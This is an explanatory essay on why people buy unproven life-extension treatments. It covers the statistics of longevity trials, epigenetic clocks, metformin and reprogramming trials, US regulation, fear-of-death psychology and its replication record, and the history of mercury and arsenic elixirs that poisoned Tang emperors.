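# Fear of Death and the Sale of Unproven Life-Extension Treatments: Cases and Regulation

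## What makes a life-extension treatment unproven

Life-extension treatments are drugs, procedures and regimens that people use in the hope of slowing ageing, living longer or even surviving death. People have bought them since antiquity, in circumstances that keep recurring. The buyer fears death or decline, and the seller offers a plausible explanation of why bodies fail and a product that fits it. Neither of them can see the result for years, and often they never do.

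Sour milk is a mild example of an unproven life-extension treatment. *From snake oil to biohacking* (Bozrova, 2026) traces its reputation as a longevity food to the biologist Ilya Mechnikov, who told a Paris audience in 1904 that putrefying bacteria in the large intestine were linked to old age, and who credited sour milk for the long lives of Bulgarians. A Bulgarian microbiologist isolated the yogurt bacterium a year later, and Mechnikov ate a pure culture of it for the rest of his life. He was a serious scientist and his idea was reasonable to test, but dairy sellers were soon promising their customers longevity, well before anyone had evidence for it.

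A life-extension claim is a claim that a product slows ageing, lengthens life or allows a person to survive death. An unproven intervention is a treatment that people sell or use before controlled human trials have shown that it works as claimed. Such a treatment may still work. The label applies more to the claim than to the substance. For example, metformin, a diabetes drug, lowers blood sugar but is unproven as a drug against ageing. Leslie (2026) reported in *U.S. agency will devote $144 million to studies that slow aging* that no treatment for ageing had ever gone through rigorous testing and won approval.

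Economists call a product a credence good when the buyer cannot judge its quality even after using it. A driver who pays for a new gearbox, for example, may never find out whether the old one would have lasted. Life-extension treatments are an extreme case. If someone takes a pill for thirty years and dies at 88, nobody can know at what age they would have died without it. Customers therefore cannot discipline the market by abandoning bad products, as they normally would, and their testimonials are close to worthless.

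An argument that fits one group of buyers can fail for another. A harmful product may take weeks or months from dying people, who see no accepted treatment that would prevent their death, but healthy people who are getting older have decades to lose. Some healthy buyers go to private longevity clinics, where programmes can cost from €10,000 to more than €100,000 a year, according to Aging-US's *Longevity Clinics* (2025). Other buyers are enthusiasts who follow the research and experiment on themselves. Austad, Kaeberlein and Miller (2026), in *Aging rate indicators and the search for anti-aging drugs*, describe growing demand for rapamycin, an immune-suppressing drug, which people get illegally or through prescriptions for unapproved uses. They suspect that many of these customers overrate their ability to pick a drug that works.

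### Why longer life is hard to prove

Drug developers test a new treatment on people in stages. Phase I trials are usually small and examine safety and dose, and they generally cannot establish benefit. Phase II trials test the treatment on a larger group, typically people who have the condition, to look for early signs of an effect and settle on a dose. Phase III trials randomly assign hundreds or thousands of people to the treatment or to a comparison such as a placebo, so that apart from the treatment the groups differ only by chance. Regulators normally want Phase III results before they let a company sell a drug. How much evidence supports a treatment described as "in clinical trials" therefore depends heavily on the phase.

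For a drug against ageing, the last stage is brutal. Suppose that 10% of an untreated group die within five years and that a drug cuts this to 9%. That would be a valuable drug, since it would prevent one death in ten. Investigators conventionally accept a 5% risk of seeing an effect where none exists (the significance level) and want at least an 80% chance of detecting a real one (the power). A standard approximation gives the number of people needed in each arm of the trial, where p₁ and p₂ are the two death rates:

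n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₁ − p₂)²

The 1.96 comes from the significance level and the 0.84 from the power. The term in square brackets measures how much the death counts will vary by chance. With death rates of 0.10 and 0.09, the trial needs about 13,500 people in each arm, or 27,000 in all, followed for five years. The expected number of deaths is then 1,350 without the drug and 1,215 with it, and the gap of 135 is nearly three times the typical chance variation of about 48. With only 1,000 people in each arm, the expected gap is ten deaths, and chance alone would typically shift it by 13.

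Under the formula, a trial needs more people to detect a small effect than a large one. If a drug halved deaths, from 10% to 5%, about 430 people in each arm would be enough to detect the difference. Sellers who promise dramatic results therefore have a poor excuse for not running a trial. The excuse is much better for researchers who expect a modest benefit, particularly in middle-aged people, few of whom die in any five-year period. Austad and colleagues estimate that proving that a longevity drug works in ageing people would take decades and cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

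Life extension is far easier to test in mice, which live only two or three years. Austad and colleagues report that in the main US government mouse programme, rapamycin lengthened median life by 23% in males and 26% in females, and that 14 drugs or combinations have lengthened life in at least one sex. A seller can therefore cite real science, but it does not show that these treatments lengthen human life.

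### Biological-age tests

When an outcome takes decades to appear, investigators may measure a surrogate marker in its place. *Selecting Appropriate Clinical Trial Endpoints for Geroscience Trials* (Kritchevsky, Zamora and colleagues, 2025) cites a US government working group's definition, in which the outcome that matters is whether patients feel better, function better or live longer, and a surrogate is only expected to predict that outcome. For example, bone density can stand in for fractures, and a trial that measures it needs far fewer people than one that waits for bones to break.

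For ageing, the favourite candidate is the epigenetic clock. Small chemical tags called methyl groups sit on DNA, and their pattern shifts with age. To build a clock, researchers measure the tags at many sites in samples from many people and fit a formula that turns the pattern into a number. The earliest clocks predict calendar age. *Do we actually need aging clocks?* points out that a clock which did this perfectly would be useful in forensics but useless for health, since it would give every 60-year-old the same result. Later clocks predict the risk of death or the pace of ageing instead. *From the lab to lifestyle* describes how companies now sell such tests directly to consumers, under names such as TruAge and myDNAge.

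A test has commercial appeal because it gives the customer a personal number within weeks, and that number can go down. For instance, *Effects of a Dietary Supplement on Systemic Aging Related Biomarkers* reports that middle-aged women who took a supplement for 12 weeks became on average 0.84 years "younger", and that 70% of them showed some reduction. The paper also states that the clinical significance needed more work.

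A difference of 0.84 years means very little for an individual buyer. Borrus, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) note in *When to Trust Epigenetic Clocks* that retesting the same person can move the result by 0.9 to 2.4 years, though newer versions of the clocks have cut this to between 0.3 and 0.8. Even if a treatment did nothing, this noise would make roughly half of its users look younger on a second test. Averaging over a group reduces the noise, so a group result is more reliable, but it can still depend on the choice of clock. Borrus and colleagues took three studies in which one clock had shown people getting younger after a change of diet, exercise or supplements. They ran 11 more clocks on the same data, and none showed a significant fall.

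They then tested how the clocks respond when something has clearly gone wrong with the body, using samples taken before and after major surgery, cancer treatment and COVID-19. Here several clocks changed in the same direction. Clocks built to predict death or the pace of ageing rose significantly in 16 of 18 tests, while those built on calendar age did so in 3 of 18. One of the calendar-age clocks made patients look significantly younger after radiotherapy and chemotherapy.

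This is decent evidence that the better clocks measure something real about health. *Responsiveness of epigenetic aging biomarkers to longevity interventions in humans* provides further evidence. Across 51 studies of treatments and lifestyle changes, the clocks trained on mortality or pace of ageing changed most and gave results consistent with one another. A person whose biological age is high on such a clock probably faces higher risks, on average, than others of the same calendar age.

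Researchers cannot yet show with any clock that lowering its reading lengthens life. Keys, Hallas and colleagues (2025), in *Emerging uncertainty on the anti-aging potential of metformin*, explain that a change in a marker is evidence of benefit only if the marker lies on the causal path between the treatment and the outcome. There is little evidence that ageing markers do. Grey hair, for example, also predicts death, but no one expects dyeing it to prolong life. The journal editorial *Epigenetic clocks* (2026) adds that researchers have begun using clocks as trial endpoints without clear evidence that the clocks reliably track a treatment's effect. When Kritchevsky and colleagues surveyed specialists in ageing and trial design, 94% agreed that no single biomarker could definitively show whether a treatment had slowed ageing.

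To validate a surrogate, researchers must show in trials that a treatment which changes the marker also improves the outcome. No such treatment exists yet for ageing, so Kritchevsky and colleagues think an accepted surrogate is unlikely until some drug has been shown to work in slower trials that measure the outcome itself. In early 2026 the US health research agency ARPA-H awarded up to $144 million to seven teams, partly to find a marker that regulators would accept, Leslie reports.

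### Metformin and partial reprogramming

Counting diseases as well as deaths is one way to shorten the trial without a surrogate. Nir Barzilai of the Albert Einstein College of Medicine and colleagues proposed such a trial, TAME (Targeting Aging with Metformin), about ten years ago. *The TAME Trial*, the official page of the American Federation for Aging Research, describes a six-year programme at 14 institutions with more than 3,000 people aged 65 to 79. The trial would compare metformin with a placebo in people without type 2 diabetes. Its main outcome is the first occurrence of heart attack, stroke, heart failure, most kinds of cancer, cognitive decline or death. The planners calculated that following 3,000 people for five years would be enough to detect a 20% reduction in this outcome.

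The trial can enroll fewer people because it uses a composite outcome. By the formula above, detecting a 20% cut in deaths alone, from 10% to 8%, would take about 3,200 people in each arm. Far more people fall ill than die, and once about a fifth of the untreated group has some event on the list, 1,500 in each arm are enough. However, Nir Barzilai told the website Lifespan.io that the trial will not yield a separate figure for mortality, so even a success would not show how much longer anyone lives.

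The TAME trial of metformin has never started. Michigan Public (2024) put its cost at $45 million to $70 million and reported that the National Institute on Aging had set aside about $5 million. Metformin is off patent and costs little more than aspirin, so no company stands to earn back the cost of the trial. In September 2026 Austad and colleagues still described cost as the obstacle, and AFAR appeals for donors on its page. Barzilai says that ARPA-H is now handling the project and that Eli Lilly plans a similar trial of one of its own drugs from the class used for diabetes and weight loss.

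Meanwhile the case for metformin has weakened. Keys and colleagues say the government mouse programme gave it to more than 800 mice and found no significant gain in lifespan in either sex. *Effect of Lifestyle or Metformin on Claims-Based Multimorbidity* (Salive, Ames and colleagues, 2025) examined 1,173 people whom an earlier trial had randomly assigned, in the late 1990s, to metformin, a lifestyle programme or a placebo. By 2020 the metformin and placebo groups did not differ in how many people had two or more chronic diseases. Barzilai objects that after the earlier trial ended, some people in the placebo group started taking metformin and some in the metformin group stopped, which would make a real difference harder to detect. But the lifestyle group was subject to the same kind of switching, and its odds of having two or more chronic diseases were still about a third lower than the placebo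 group's, so the objection is weaker than Barzilai suggests. The question remains open, which is the argument for running TAME or a similar trial. Barzilai says longevity doctors have already adopted metformin.

The other candidate, partial reprogramming, is much newer and riskier. It switches on a few genes that push an adult cell back towards a younger state, stopping before the cell loses its specialized identity. Life Biosciences, a Boston company co-founded by the Harvard geneticist David Sinclair, has used this idea to develop a treatment called ER-100. A virus carries three genes into the nerve cells that connect the eye to the brain. The genes switch on when the patient takes the antibiotic doxycycline and off when the patient stops. Scientific American's *World-first* explains that this switch is a precaution, because researchers fear that reprogramming could make some cells cancerous.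 Side effects are also less likely to be fatal in the eye.

Life Biosciences (2026) announced on 9 June that it had treated the first participant in a Phase I trial of its treatment, ER-100. *As billionaires chase immortality, this startup cofounded by a Harvard genetics professor* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reported that the company had won approval from the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), but this was approval to run the trial. The company plans to treat up to 12 people, starting with glaucoma and later including a sudden form of optic nerve damage. The trial mainly tests whether they tolerate the treatment, and also measures their vision. If it goes well, any later trial of effectiveness will have to show that ER-100 treats glaucoma, which is different from slowing ageing, according to Axios' *Longevity medicine's do-or-die moment*. The company's chief scientist told Scientific American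 that it was not attempting whole-body rejuvenation for now.

### Who polices what in the United States

The choice of glaucoma also reflects the law. Under a rule known as premarket approval, a company may not sell a new drug until the FDA has accepted evidence that it is safe and effective. The FDA assesses drugs disease by disease and does not classify ageing as a disease, so TAME's planners had to negotiate their composite outcome with the agency, which accepted it.

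Once the FDA has approved a drug for one disease, doctors may prescribe it for another purpose. This off-label prescribing allows healthy people to legally get metformin or rapamycin for ageing. Dietary supplements do not need premarket approval, and their sellers need little or no evidence that the products work. Sellers may not claim outright that a supplement slows ageing, but Austad and colleagues observe that marketers easily give customers that impression.

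The Federal Trade Commission (FTC) oversees most advertising and can act against sellers who make deceptive health claims or lack evidence for them, while the FDA regulates advertisements for prescription drugs. The states license doctors, and a state medical board can discipline or suspend a doctor whose treatment of patients falls below accepted standards. Clinics selling cells and sellers of injectable peptides have operated in the gaps between these regulators' powers. Medical boards in particular depend heavily on complaints, and customers who cannot tell whether a treatment worked have little reason to file one.

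## Does fear of death drive people to untested treatments?

Desperation is the usual explanation for why people buy untested treatments, but it fits only some buyers. A desperate person expects death or severe decline soon and sees no accepted treatment that would prevent it. That does not describe a healthy 45-year-old who takes rapamycin. The difference matters because a common argument for letting people take unproven drugs assumes that they are dying.

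### The nothing-to-lose argument

According to the nothing-to-lose argument, a dying person may reasonably accept any risk because death is coming anyway. Arithmetic partly supports this. Suppose a treatment has a 1% chance of adding ten years of life and a 20% chance of causing immediate death. Anyone who takes it gains an average of 0.01 × 10 = 0.1 years. The average loss depends on how long they would have lived without it. Someone with six months left loses 0.20 × 0.5 = 0.1 years and breaks even, while someone with thirty years left loses 0.20 × 30 = 6 years, sixty times the gain.

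Let p be the chance of benefit, G the years gained, q the chance that the treatment kills, and L the years the person has left. The gamble raises life expectancy only when

p × G > q × L

To be worth the risk for a person with thirty years left, the treatment would have to kill fewer than one user in 300, or offer better than a 60% chance of the ten extra years. The argument therefore does not apply to healthy people as it does to dying ones. It also does not justify every risk for the dying. If the chance of immediate death were 30%, the patient with six months left would lose more time on average than they gained.

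The estimate of p is the least reliable number in the sum. When nobody has tested a treatment, 1% is a guess, and the true chance could as easily be one in 10,000. The patient with six months left would then gain about nine hours on average and lose about five weeks. Buyers are also likely to guess too high, because when patients' opinions of a worthless treatment vary, those who overrate it most are the most likely to pay for it.

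The calculation also leaves out several losses. Patients who spend money on the treatment have less for their families. Pain can matter more than the risk of death. If side effects halve the value of the last six months for the four in five patients who survive the treatment, the expected loss from that alone is equivalent to 0.2 years of life, twice the expected gain. Some patients give up care that works, and others lose their chance to join a clinical trial because investigators often turn away people who have recently taken another experimental drug.

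For healthy people the largest omission is usually the value of waiting for better evidence. Imagine a pill that has an even chance of adding two years to a person's life and an even chance of taking one away. Taking it today is worth half a year on average, so it looks like a good bet. But suppose that a trial will settle the question in five years, and that starting five years late forfeits a tenth of the benefit. Someone who waits will take the pill only if it works, and waiting is worth 0.5 × 1.8 = 0.9 years. Waiting stays ahead as long as the delay forfeits less than half of the benefit. Impatient buyers do have a point when the trial would take decades, or when nobody will pay for it, as has happened with metformin. Even so, a healthy person can usually afford to wait a while and a dying person cannot. (One Chinese emperor took the same view of his elixir and postponed it.)

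### What seriously ill people accept

Becker, Murphy and Philipson try to explain why people spend so much on medical care just before they die. In *The Value of Life Near its End and Terminal Care* (2007), they argue that the usual estimates of what a year of life is worth do not apply at the end of life. Money is of little use to someone who is about to die, apart from what they want to leave to others, so they give up little by spending it on a small chance of survival. They also stress the importance of keeping hope alive. If this is right, a patient who spends their savings on a treatment that is unlikely to work may be acting sensibly.

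Fischer, Telser and Zweifel (2018) tested the theory on 1,529 Swiss adults in an experiment summarised by the website Healthcare Economist. Participants imagined having terminal cancer and chose between treatments that differed in survival time, quality of life and chance of cure. From these choices, the researchers estimated that people would pay about $43,000 for a 1% chance of cure. Participants also valued six extra months more when they imagined having three months to live than when they imagined having six. The results supported four of the theory's five predictions. The researchers could not test the fifth, that people facing certain death would pay close to everything they own, because they had no data on wealth.

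Those respondents were imagining both the illness and the money they would spend. Patients who have been through chemotherapy are choosier. *Preferences for chemotherapy in patients with advanced non-small cell lung cancer* (1998) describes interviews with 81 people who had already received it for advanced lung cancer. The interviewers described a patient who would live four months without treatment, and asked how much extra life would make chemotherapy worth having. The median answer was 4.5 months if the side effects were mild and nine months if they were severe, which would more than triple the patient's remaining life. When the interviewers offered a gain of three months, only 22% chose chemotherapy over supportive care, but 68% chose it if it would substantially reduce their symptoms without prolonging life.

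So most of these patients thought the patient in the scenario still had something to lose, and they cared a good deal about what the remaining months would be like. But their answers varied widely. Several would have accepted chemotherapy for one extra week, while others would have refused it even for two extra years. A clinic can stay in business by selling only to the minority who will try almost anything.

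The Swiss and American results may be compatible. The lung cancer patients were choosing among definite numbers of months, whereas the Swiss participants could pay for a chance of a cure. If dying people value a small chance of a cure far more than a short but certain extension of life, that would help explain why sellers of unproven treatments promise recovery rather than another ten weeks. This is speculative, since the two studies used different methods on very different people.

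Some patients accept poor odds of benefit because they misunderstand what they are being offered. One such misunderstanding, called therapeutic misconception, is mistaking an experiment for treatment. In a typical Phase I trial, investigators raise the dose from one group of participants to the next to find out how much people can tolerate. A participant may believe that a doctor chose the dose to suit them, when it depended on when they joined. Clinics that charge for "experimental therapy" can profit from the reverse confusion, because their customers may think they are contributing to research even though the clinic has no comparison group and publishes nothing.

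Patients misjudge ordinary treatment too. The review *Expectations of outcomes in patients with colorectal cancer* covers eight studies of chemotherapy, in which patients tended to overestimate its benefits. In one study, only a third of patients recognised that chemotherapy offered them no chance of cure. Patients also often thought that a treatment had to hurt to work. Anyone who believes this will take severe side effects as a good sign, which is dangerous when the product is untested.

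Better information might not reduce demand by much. *Change of genitourinary cancer patients' perception and expectations* compared people on their first, second and third courses of drug treatment. Doctors normally start each new course after the previous one has stopped working. The share who correctly understood the aim of the treatment rose from 67% to 79% and then 93%, but more than 80% were willing to have the treatment at every stage. However, patients who no longer wanted treatment would mostly have dropped out before the third course. The drugs were also accepted ones that doctors recommended, and patients might be warier of an unproven injection.

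### Patients who turned down effective treatment

Desperation doesn't fully explain why people choose alternative treatments, because some patients choose them for cancers that doctors can often cure. Johnson, Park and colleagues (2018) identified 281 Americans with breast, prostate, lung or colorectal cancer that had not spread to distant organs, who chose alternative medicine and had no surgery, chemotherapy, radiotherapy or hormone therapy. Compared with patients who had conventional treatment, they were more likely to be well off, to have few other illnesses, and to have stage II or III cancer, which is more advanced than stage I but which doctors can still often treat successfully.

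Many of them appear to have died because of this choice. Boyle (2018), in *Cancer patients who choose alternative medicine are richer, smarter, and more likely*, reported that patients who chose alternative medicine had a higher risk of death from breast, colorectal and lung cancer. Headlines put the overall risk at 2.5 times that of conventionally treated patients. Natural Medicine Journal's *Use of Alternative Medicine for Cancer and Its Impact on Survival* (2017) listed several such headlines and called some of them plainly misleading. The patients were not randomly assigned to treatments, so other differences between the groups could explain part of the gap. Those differences would have to be large to explain all of it, and two known differences, wealth and good general health, should have helped the patients who chose alternative medicine.

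A second study by the same team compared 258 patients who used complementary medicine alongside at least one conventional treatment with 1,032 similar patients who used none. *Cancer Patients Using Alternative Medicine Twice As Likely To Die* (2018) reports that 7% of the users refused surgery and that users died at about twice the rate of the others. But according to AJMC's *Refusing Conventional Cancer Treatment for CAM Carries More Risk, Study Says*, the link was no longer statistically significant once the researchers took refused and delayed treatment into account. The death rate among users was then 1.39 times that of non-users, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.83 to 2.33, which includes both a modest benefit and a doubling of the death rate. Still, the likeliest reading is that much of the damage came from the treatment patients turned down, and less from whatever they took.

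A product with no side effects can therefore be deadly if someone chooses it over an effective treatment. If surgery would give someone an 80% chance of living another twenty years and a diet would give them a 40% chance, choosing the diet shortens their expected life by eight years.

These patients had an accepted treatment available, so they were not desperate in the sense of having no other option. Cancer records can show which treatments they chose but not their reasons. Fear may still have driven them, though in some cases it was probably fear of surgery or chemotherapy rather than of death. One study in the colorectal cancer review found that some patients would risk a shorter life because they worried about side effects.

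### Terror management theory

Terror management theory, which a group of American psychologists proposed in 1986, makes the more ambitious claim that fear of death shapes the behaviour even of people who are in no danger. People know they will die, and would find this distressing if they dwelt on it. The theory's proponents think that people protect themselves by investing in a culture and its values, which give them a sense of purpose that outlasts their own lives. If they are right, an advertisement that reminds people of ageing and death might make them more eager for a product that promises an escape from both.

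Psychologists usually test the theory by reminding people of their own death, which they call mortality salience. In a well-known experiment from 1994, some American participants wrote about their own death while others wrote about watching television. All then judged the writers of two essays, one favourable to the United States and one critical. Those who had written about death showed a stronger preference for the pro-American writer. Researchers ran hundreds of similar experiments. Burke and colleagues pooled the published ones in 2010 and found an average effect of 0.82 standard deviations, which is very large for social psychology.

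In *Many Labs 4* (Klein, Vitiello and Ratliff, 2019), 21 American laboratories tried to repeat the 1994 result with more than 2,200 people. About half of the laboratories followed a procedure they had developed with several of the original researchers, and the others designed their own without expert help. The organisers wanted to know whether the expert advice would make a difference, but they could not find out because neither group found the effect. The final estimate of the effect was 0.07 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.17.

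Defenders of the theory had two main replies. First, the laboratories collected their data between September 2016 and May 2017, around the election of Donald Trump, when attitudes to America may have been unusual. At least one of the original researchers had said that they would not run the study then. Second, Chatard, Hirschberger and Pyszczynski pointed out in 2020 that the published plan had called for at least 40 people in each condition at each laboratory. When they left out the laboratories that fell short, they found a significant effect.

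In *Improving Statistical Analysis in Team Science*, Hoogeveen, Berkhout and colleagues reanalysed the data under all 45 distinct combinations of the exclusion rules that either side had defended. In 43 of them, the evidence pointed against the effect. The other two favoured it only weakly, by factors of 1.5 and 1.7, and used less than half of the data. With nearly everyone included, the data favoured no effect over a consistent positive one by about ten to one. The defenders' strictest rules left 225 people, a tenth of the original sample, too few to settle the question. Their objection to the departure from the plan was fair, but accepting it does not restore support for the effect.

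One failed replication, even a large one, does not refute a whole literature. In *Managing the terror of publication bias* (2025), Chen and colleagues examined between 643 and 825 studies, depending on the analysis. Their statistical methods gave conflicting answers, but they concluded that some studies had detected real effects, most were too small, and many individual findings may be spurious. They recommended that future researchers plan for a correlation of 0.18, equivalent to a difference of about 0.37 standard deviations. Past studies averaged about 28 people per group, enough to detect an effect of that size only about a quarter of the time. A literature full of positive results therefore suggests that many negative ones went unpublished.

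Replication Index's *R.I.P Terror Management* (2025) takes a harsher view of the same data. It estimates that about 11% of all studies run, including unpublished ones, would have given a significant result, with a plausible range of 5% to 21%. Chance alone would produce 5%, so every positive result in the literature could be a false positive, although the data do not show that this is the case.

There is better evidence for the more modest claim that reminding people of death brings death to mind, though only slightly. Rife, Lambert and colleagues (2025), in *Registered Replication Report*, had 3,447 students at 22 laboratories write about either death or dental pain. Some of the students then filled in the missing letters of 25 words, six of which could become words such as "coffin" or "grave". Those who had written about death produced 0.17 more of these words on average than those who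 had written about dental pain. Students who read a short news article before the word task produced fewer death-related words than those who began it at once, whereas many of the theory's supporters expect the effect to appear after a delay.

Only a few experiments have looked at life extension itself. In *Mortality salience, religiosity, and indefinite life extension*, Pyszczynski, Greenberg and colleagues (2017) found that reminding less religious people of death increased their support for extending life indefinitely. Reading an essay that presented the idea as plausible had the same effect. In another experiment, *Natural but not supernatural literal immortality affirmation*, 360 atheists read about either an afterlife or medical life extension. A reminder of death made those who had read about an afterlife more defensive of their secular values, but not those who had read about medical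 life extension, perhaps because the thought of a medical escape had calmed them.

Both results are what the theory predicts, but 21 laboratories could not reproduce the standard finding of the literature they belong to. The experiments also measured opinions, not purchases. They do not establish that a passing thought of death makes healthy people want unproven treatments. Fear of death may still be strong, since a cancer diagnosis is a far stronger reminder of death than a writing exercise, and researchers cannot assign diagnoses at random.

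### Who wants a longer life

In surveys, people's beliefs about death predict their interest in life extension quite well. Freethink describes a 2017 study in which people who expected death to be the end were more supportive of life extension than those who believed in an afterlife, and the association was much stronger than is usual in social science. Lifshin, Helm and colleagues note in *Women Want the Heavens, Men Want the Earth* that women and more religious people usually view life extension less favourably.

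The pattern extends to mind uploading. *Would you exchange your soul for immortality?* (2023) asked 1,007 people to judge a fictional scientist who copies his mind into a computer and whose body dies in the process. Moral approval averaged 4.58 on a seven-point scale among those who believed in no afterlife and 3.91 among those who believed in one. Earlier research by the same group had linked approval to fear of death, but also to an interest in science fiction. These are correlations, and people who approve of the scientist's decision may not want to do the same.

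Cryonics, the storage of a legally dead body or head at very low temperature in the hope of later revival, attracts similar people. The reader survey *Interest in Biostasis* found more interest among younger people, non-religious people and those who work with computers. The greater interest among younger people suggests that nearness to death does not drive demand. *Worldwide Cryonics Attitudes About the Body, Cryopreservation, and Revival* counted only about 300 people in storage and 1,200 more enrolled. Far more people than that fear death, so fear alone cannot be sufficient. A customer must also find the technology believable, be able to pay for it and have no religious hope that makes it seem unnecessary.

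### Which buyers are desperate

Desperation best explains why people buy untested treatments when they have a fatal illness and no accepted treatment left. They can't wait long for evidence, and they have little other use for their money. They may also value the hope itself, even if the treatment fails. If customers are paying partly for hope, a seller has a strong incentive to keep them from learning how poor their chances are.

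The nothing-to-lose argument is harder to apply to people with a severe but non-fatal condition. Someone with constant joint pain may feel as desperate as a cancer patient and have as few options, yet have twenty or thirty years left to live. Desperation may well explain why such people buy untested treatments, but the argument doesn't justify their accepting a serious risk of death.

Distrust of medicine and persuasion by sellers better explain why some patients refuse an effective treatment. When Yale Cancer Center announced the second cancer study, its lead author, Skyler Johnson, said that there was "a great deal of confusion" about complementary therapies, and that sellers seemed to be marketing them as effective cancer treatments, or patients seemed to be understanding them that way. Cary Gross, a co-author, called for research into where the misinformation came from. Neither had measured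 patients' exposure to advertising, so their view is informed opinion. But it fits the finding that the patients in the first study were comparatively well off, since sellers have most to gain from customers with money.

Healthy, ageing people who buy these treatments are not desperate. Most of them presumably dislike the thought of dying, but so do people who buy nothing, so that dislike alone doesn't explain the purchases. Status may matter at private longevity clinics, where the price can be part of the appeal, although rich people would buy more of almost any health service because they can afford it. Among self-experimenters and cryonics members, curiosity and a taste for new technology seem at least as important as fear.

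Persuasion and desperation are easier to separate across a whole market than in any one customer, because a good seller uses the customer's existing fears. The number of people with incurable diseases changes slowly, so if desperation alone drove demand, sales should change slowly too, apart from sharp falls when an effective treatment arrives. If sellers create much of the demand, sales should jump when clinics open and advertise, and drop when regulators stop them.

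## Immortality elixirs at the Chinese court

For more than a thousand years, Chinese emperors and aristocrats swallowed mineral elixirs in the hope of escaping death, and many died of metal poisoning despite plenty of warning. *Healing with Poisons* (Liu, 2021) describes the death in 794 of Li Baozhen, a general who took 20,000 of an alchemist's pellets at 62 and lay unconscious for many days. A Daoist adept purged him with lard, and he recovered. The alchemist then scolded him for giving up when he had almost become immortal, so Li took another 3,000 pellets and died.

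Li, who was old and emaciated, is a fairly good example of a desperate buyer. Emperor Ai of the Jin dynasty fits that description much less well, because he was young and had a great deal to lose. He began taking elixirs at 24, took too many, could no longer follow affairs of state, and died a year later.

### Ingredients and theory

Alchemists made most elixirs by heating minerals in a sealed vessel. The usual ingredients included cinnabar (the red ore of mercury), liquid mercury, lead, sulphur, and two arsenic compounds, realgar and orpiment. Tao Hongjing, a Daoist scholar of medicine who made elixirs for Emperor Wu of the Liang dynasty, packed 31 pounds of minerals into an earthenware crucible for one recipe. These included 16 pounds of cinnabar and mercury and nine pounds of the arsenic compounds. He heated the crucible for ninety days and collected what had stuck to the inside of its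 upper half.

The theory behind the elixirs came from observing how minerals changed when heated. Heating cinnabar produces silvery mercury, and adding sulphur turns the mercury back into red powder. Liu and Kuriyama (2020), in *Fluid Being*, explain that alchemists could repeat this cycle endlessly, whereas herbs burned to ash. Gold also lasted without decaying. Ge Hong, a fourth-century writer whose work guided later alchemists, concluded that people who swallowed such durable substances would become durable themselves.

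Needham (1975), in *The Elixir Concept and Chemical Medicine in East and West*, gives two reasons why the idea of an immortality elixir arose in China. First, Chinese religion held that people could become immortal in a refined version of their bodies and stay within the natural world, on earth or among the stars. A drug could plausibly produce that, but it could hardly send a soul to a Christian heaven. Second, Chinese doctors did not share the long-standing prejudice against mineral drugs among European followers of the ancient physician Galen.

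The Chinese doctors were right that a poison can be a medicine. Liu points out that arsenic trioxide is now the most effective drug for one form of leukaemia. A team in Harbin discovered its value in the 1970s while studying a local cancer remedy that also contained mercury and toad venom. The Harbin researchers tested their idea on patients with the disease, whereas Ge Hong reasoned that eating gold would make people durable because gold is durable. There is no good evidence that he ever made an elixir.

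### Symptoms in the histories

In *Elixir poisoning in medieval China* (1959), Needham and Ho Peng-Yoke compared Chinese accounts of elixir users with the known symptoms of mercury, lead and arsenic poisoning. Mercury can make people abnormally irritable, and some later become manic, melancholic or mentally impaired. The official history of the Tang dynasty describes similar symptoms in the emperor Wuzong, who lost control of his temper after taking elixirs and, in his last illness, could not speak for ten days at a time.

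Changes of temper are weak evidence of poisoning on their own, because irritability is common among both sick people and emperors. The physical symptoms are more convincing. *The Record from the Stone Wall of the Great Clarity*, an alchemical manual of 758 or 759, lists the effects a user should expect: itching as if worms were crawling over the skin, swollen hands and feet, weak limbs, vomiting, diarrhoea and headaches. Many of these are characteristic of acute metal poisoning. Its compiler was defending elixirs, so he had no motive to invent unpleasant effects.

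Ye Mengde, an official (1077–1148), described a friend who boasted of his health and strength and took an elixir for three years. Ulcers then broke out on the friend's chest, his neck swelled, and he died after ten months of suffering. His doctors found cinnabar powder in his pus and blood.

### Xianzong, Muzong and Wuzong

Elixir use peaked under the Tang dynasty (618–907). In 818 the emperor Xianzong hired the alchemist Liu Mi and, according to the magazine The World of Chinese, made him governor of a prefecture so that he could gather ingredients on a nearby mountain. After taking the elixirs, Xianzong began behaving strangely. He took offence so easily at the officials he met each day that he nearly filled the prisons. Palace eunuchs murdered him in 820, perhaps because they feared his rages, so the elixirs were at most an indirect cause of his death.

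Emperor Muzong executed the alchemists who had served his father, Xianzong, but then started taking elixirs himself. In 823 an official reminded him that his father had believed the alchemists' nonsense and fallen ill, and asked how he could repeat the mistake. Muzong appreciated the argument, but he soon fell ill and died in 824. Wuzong, who also took elixirs, reigned from 840 until his death in 846.

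Wuzong's uncle Xuanzong succeeded him and seems to have learned a partial lesson, since he favoured elixirs made from plants. One was a tincture of ivy in wine, which he gave up when he heard that it had killed people. He later accepted cinnabar from a medical official who had heated it to remove its poison. He developed ulcers and died in 859, and a writer of the time blamed the cinnabar.

Historians disagree on how many Tang emperors died from elixirs. Liu counts five, Liu and Kuriyama count at least five, and other accounts give six. The counts probably differ because of how historians treat murders. Xianzong's death is one difficult case, and another is the death of Muzong's young successor Jingzong, whom eunuchs are said to have killed with poisonous elixirs.

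Across Chinese history, elixirs killed few emperors. *The short-lived Chinese emperors* (Zhao, Zhu and Sui, 2006) attributes 3.3% of imperial deaths to drug toxicity, 28.2% to homicide and 66.4% to disease. The sample was 241 emperors, according to *Lifespan, preindustrial times, and commoners*, an online discussion of the paper, so about eight died from drugs and 68 were murdered. The eight seem to include the First Emperor, who died in 210 BCE, although the allegation that he was poisoned came later. But the deaths were concentrated in time, and the histories blame elixirs, wholly or partly, for the deaths of at least four of the six emperors who reigned between 805 and 859.

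Those histories are not neutral. The scholar-officials who wrote them were mostly Confucians, who competed with Daoists and Buddhists for influence over the emperor, and a ruler who died from trusting alchemists made a useful moral example. In 819 the scholar Han Yu protested to Xianzong about a plan to parade a bone of the Buddha. According to Stanford University's *Memorial on the Bones of the Buddha*, he contrasted this foreign religion with ancient Chinese teachings, which he claimed were proven to provide longevity. So at least one critic of the emperor's religious interests also made a claim about life extension. Elixir poisoning was also a convenient explanation for anyone who wanted to hide a murder. The chroniclers may have exaggerated the number of imperial deaths from elixirs, but they can't have invented the danger, because the alchemists' own manuals describe it.

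### How belief survived the deaths

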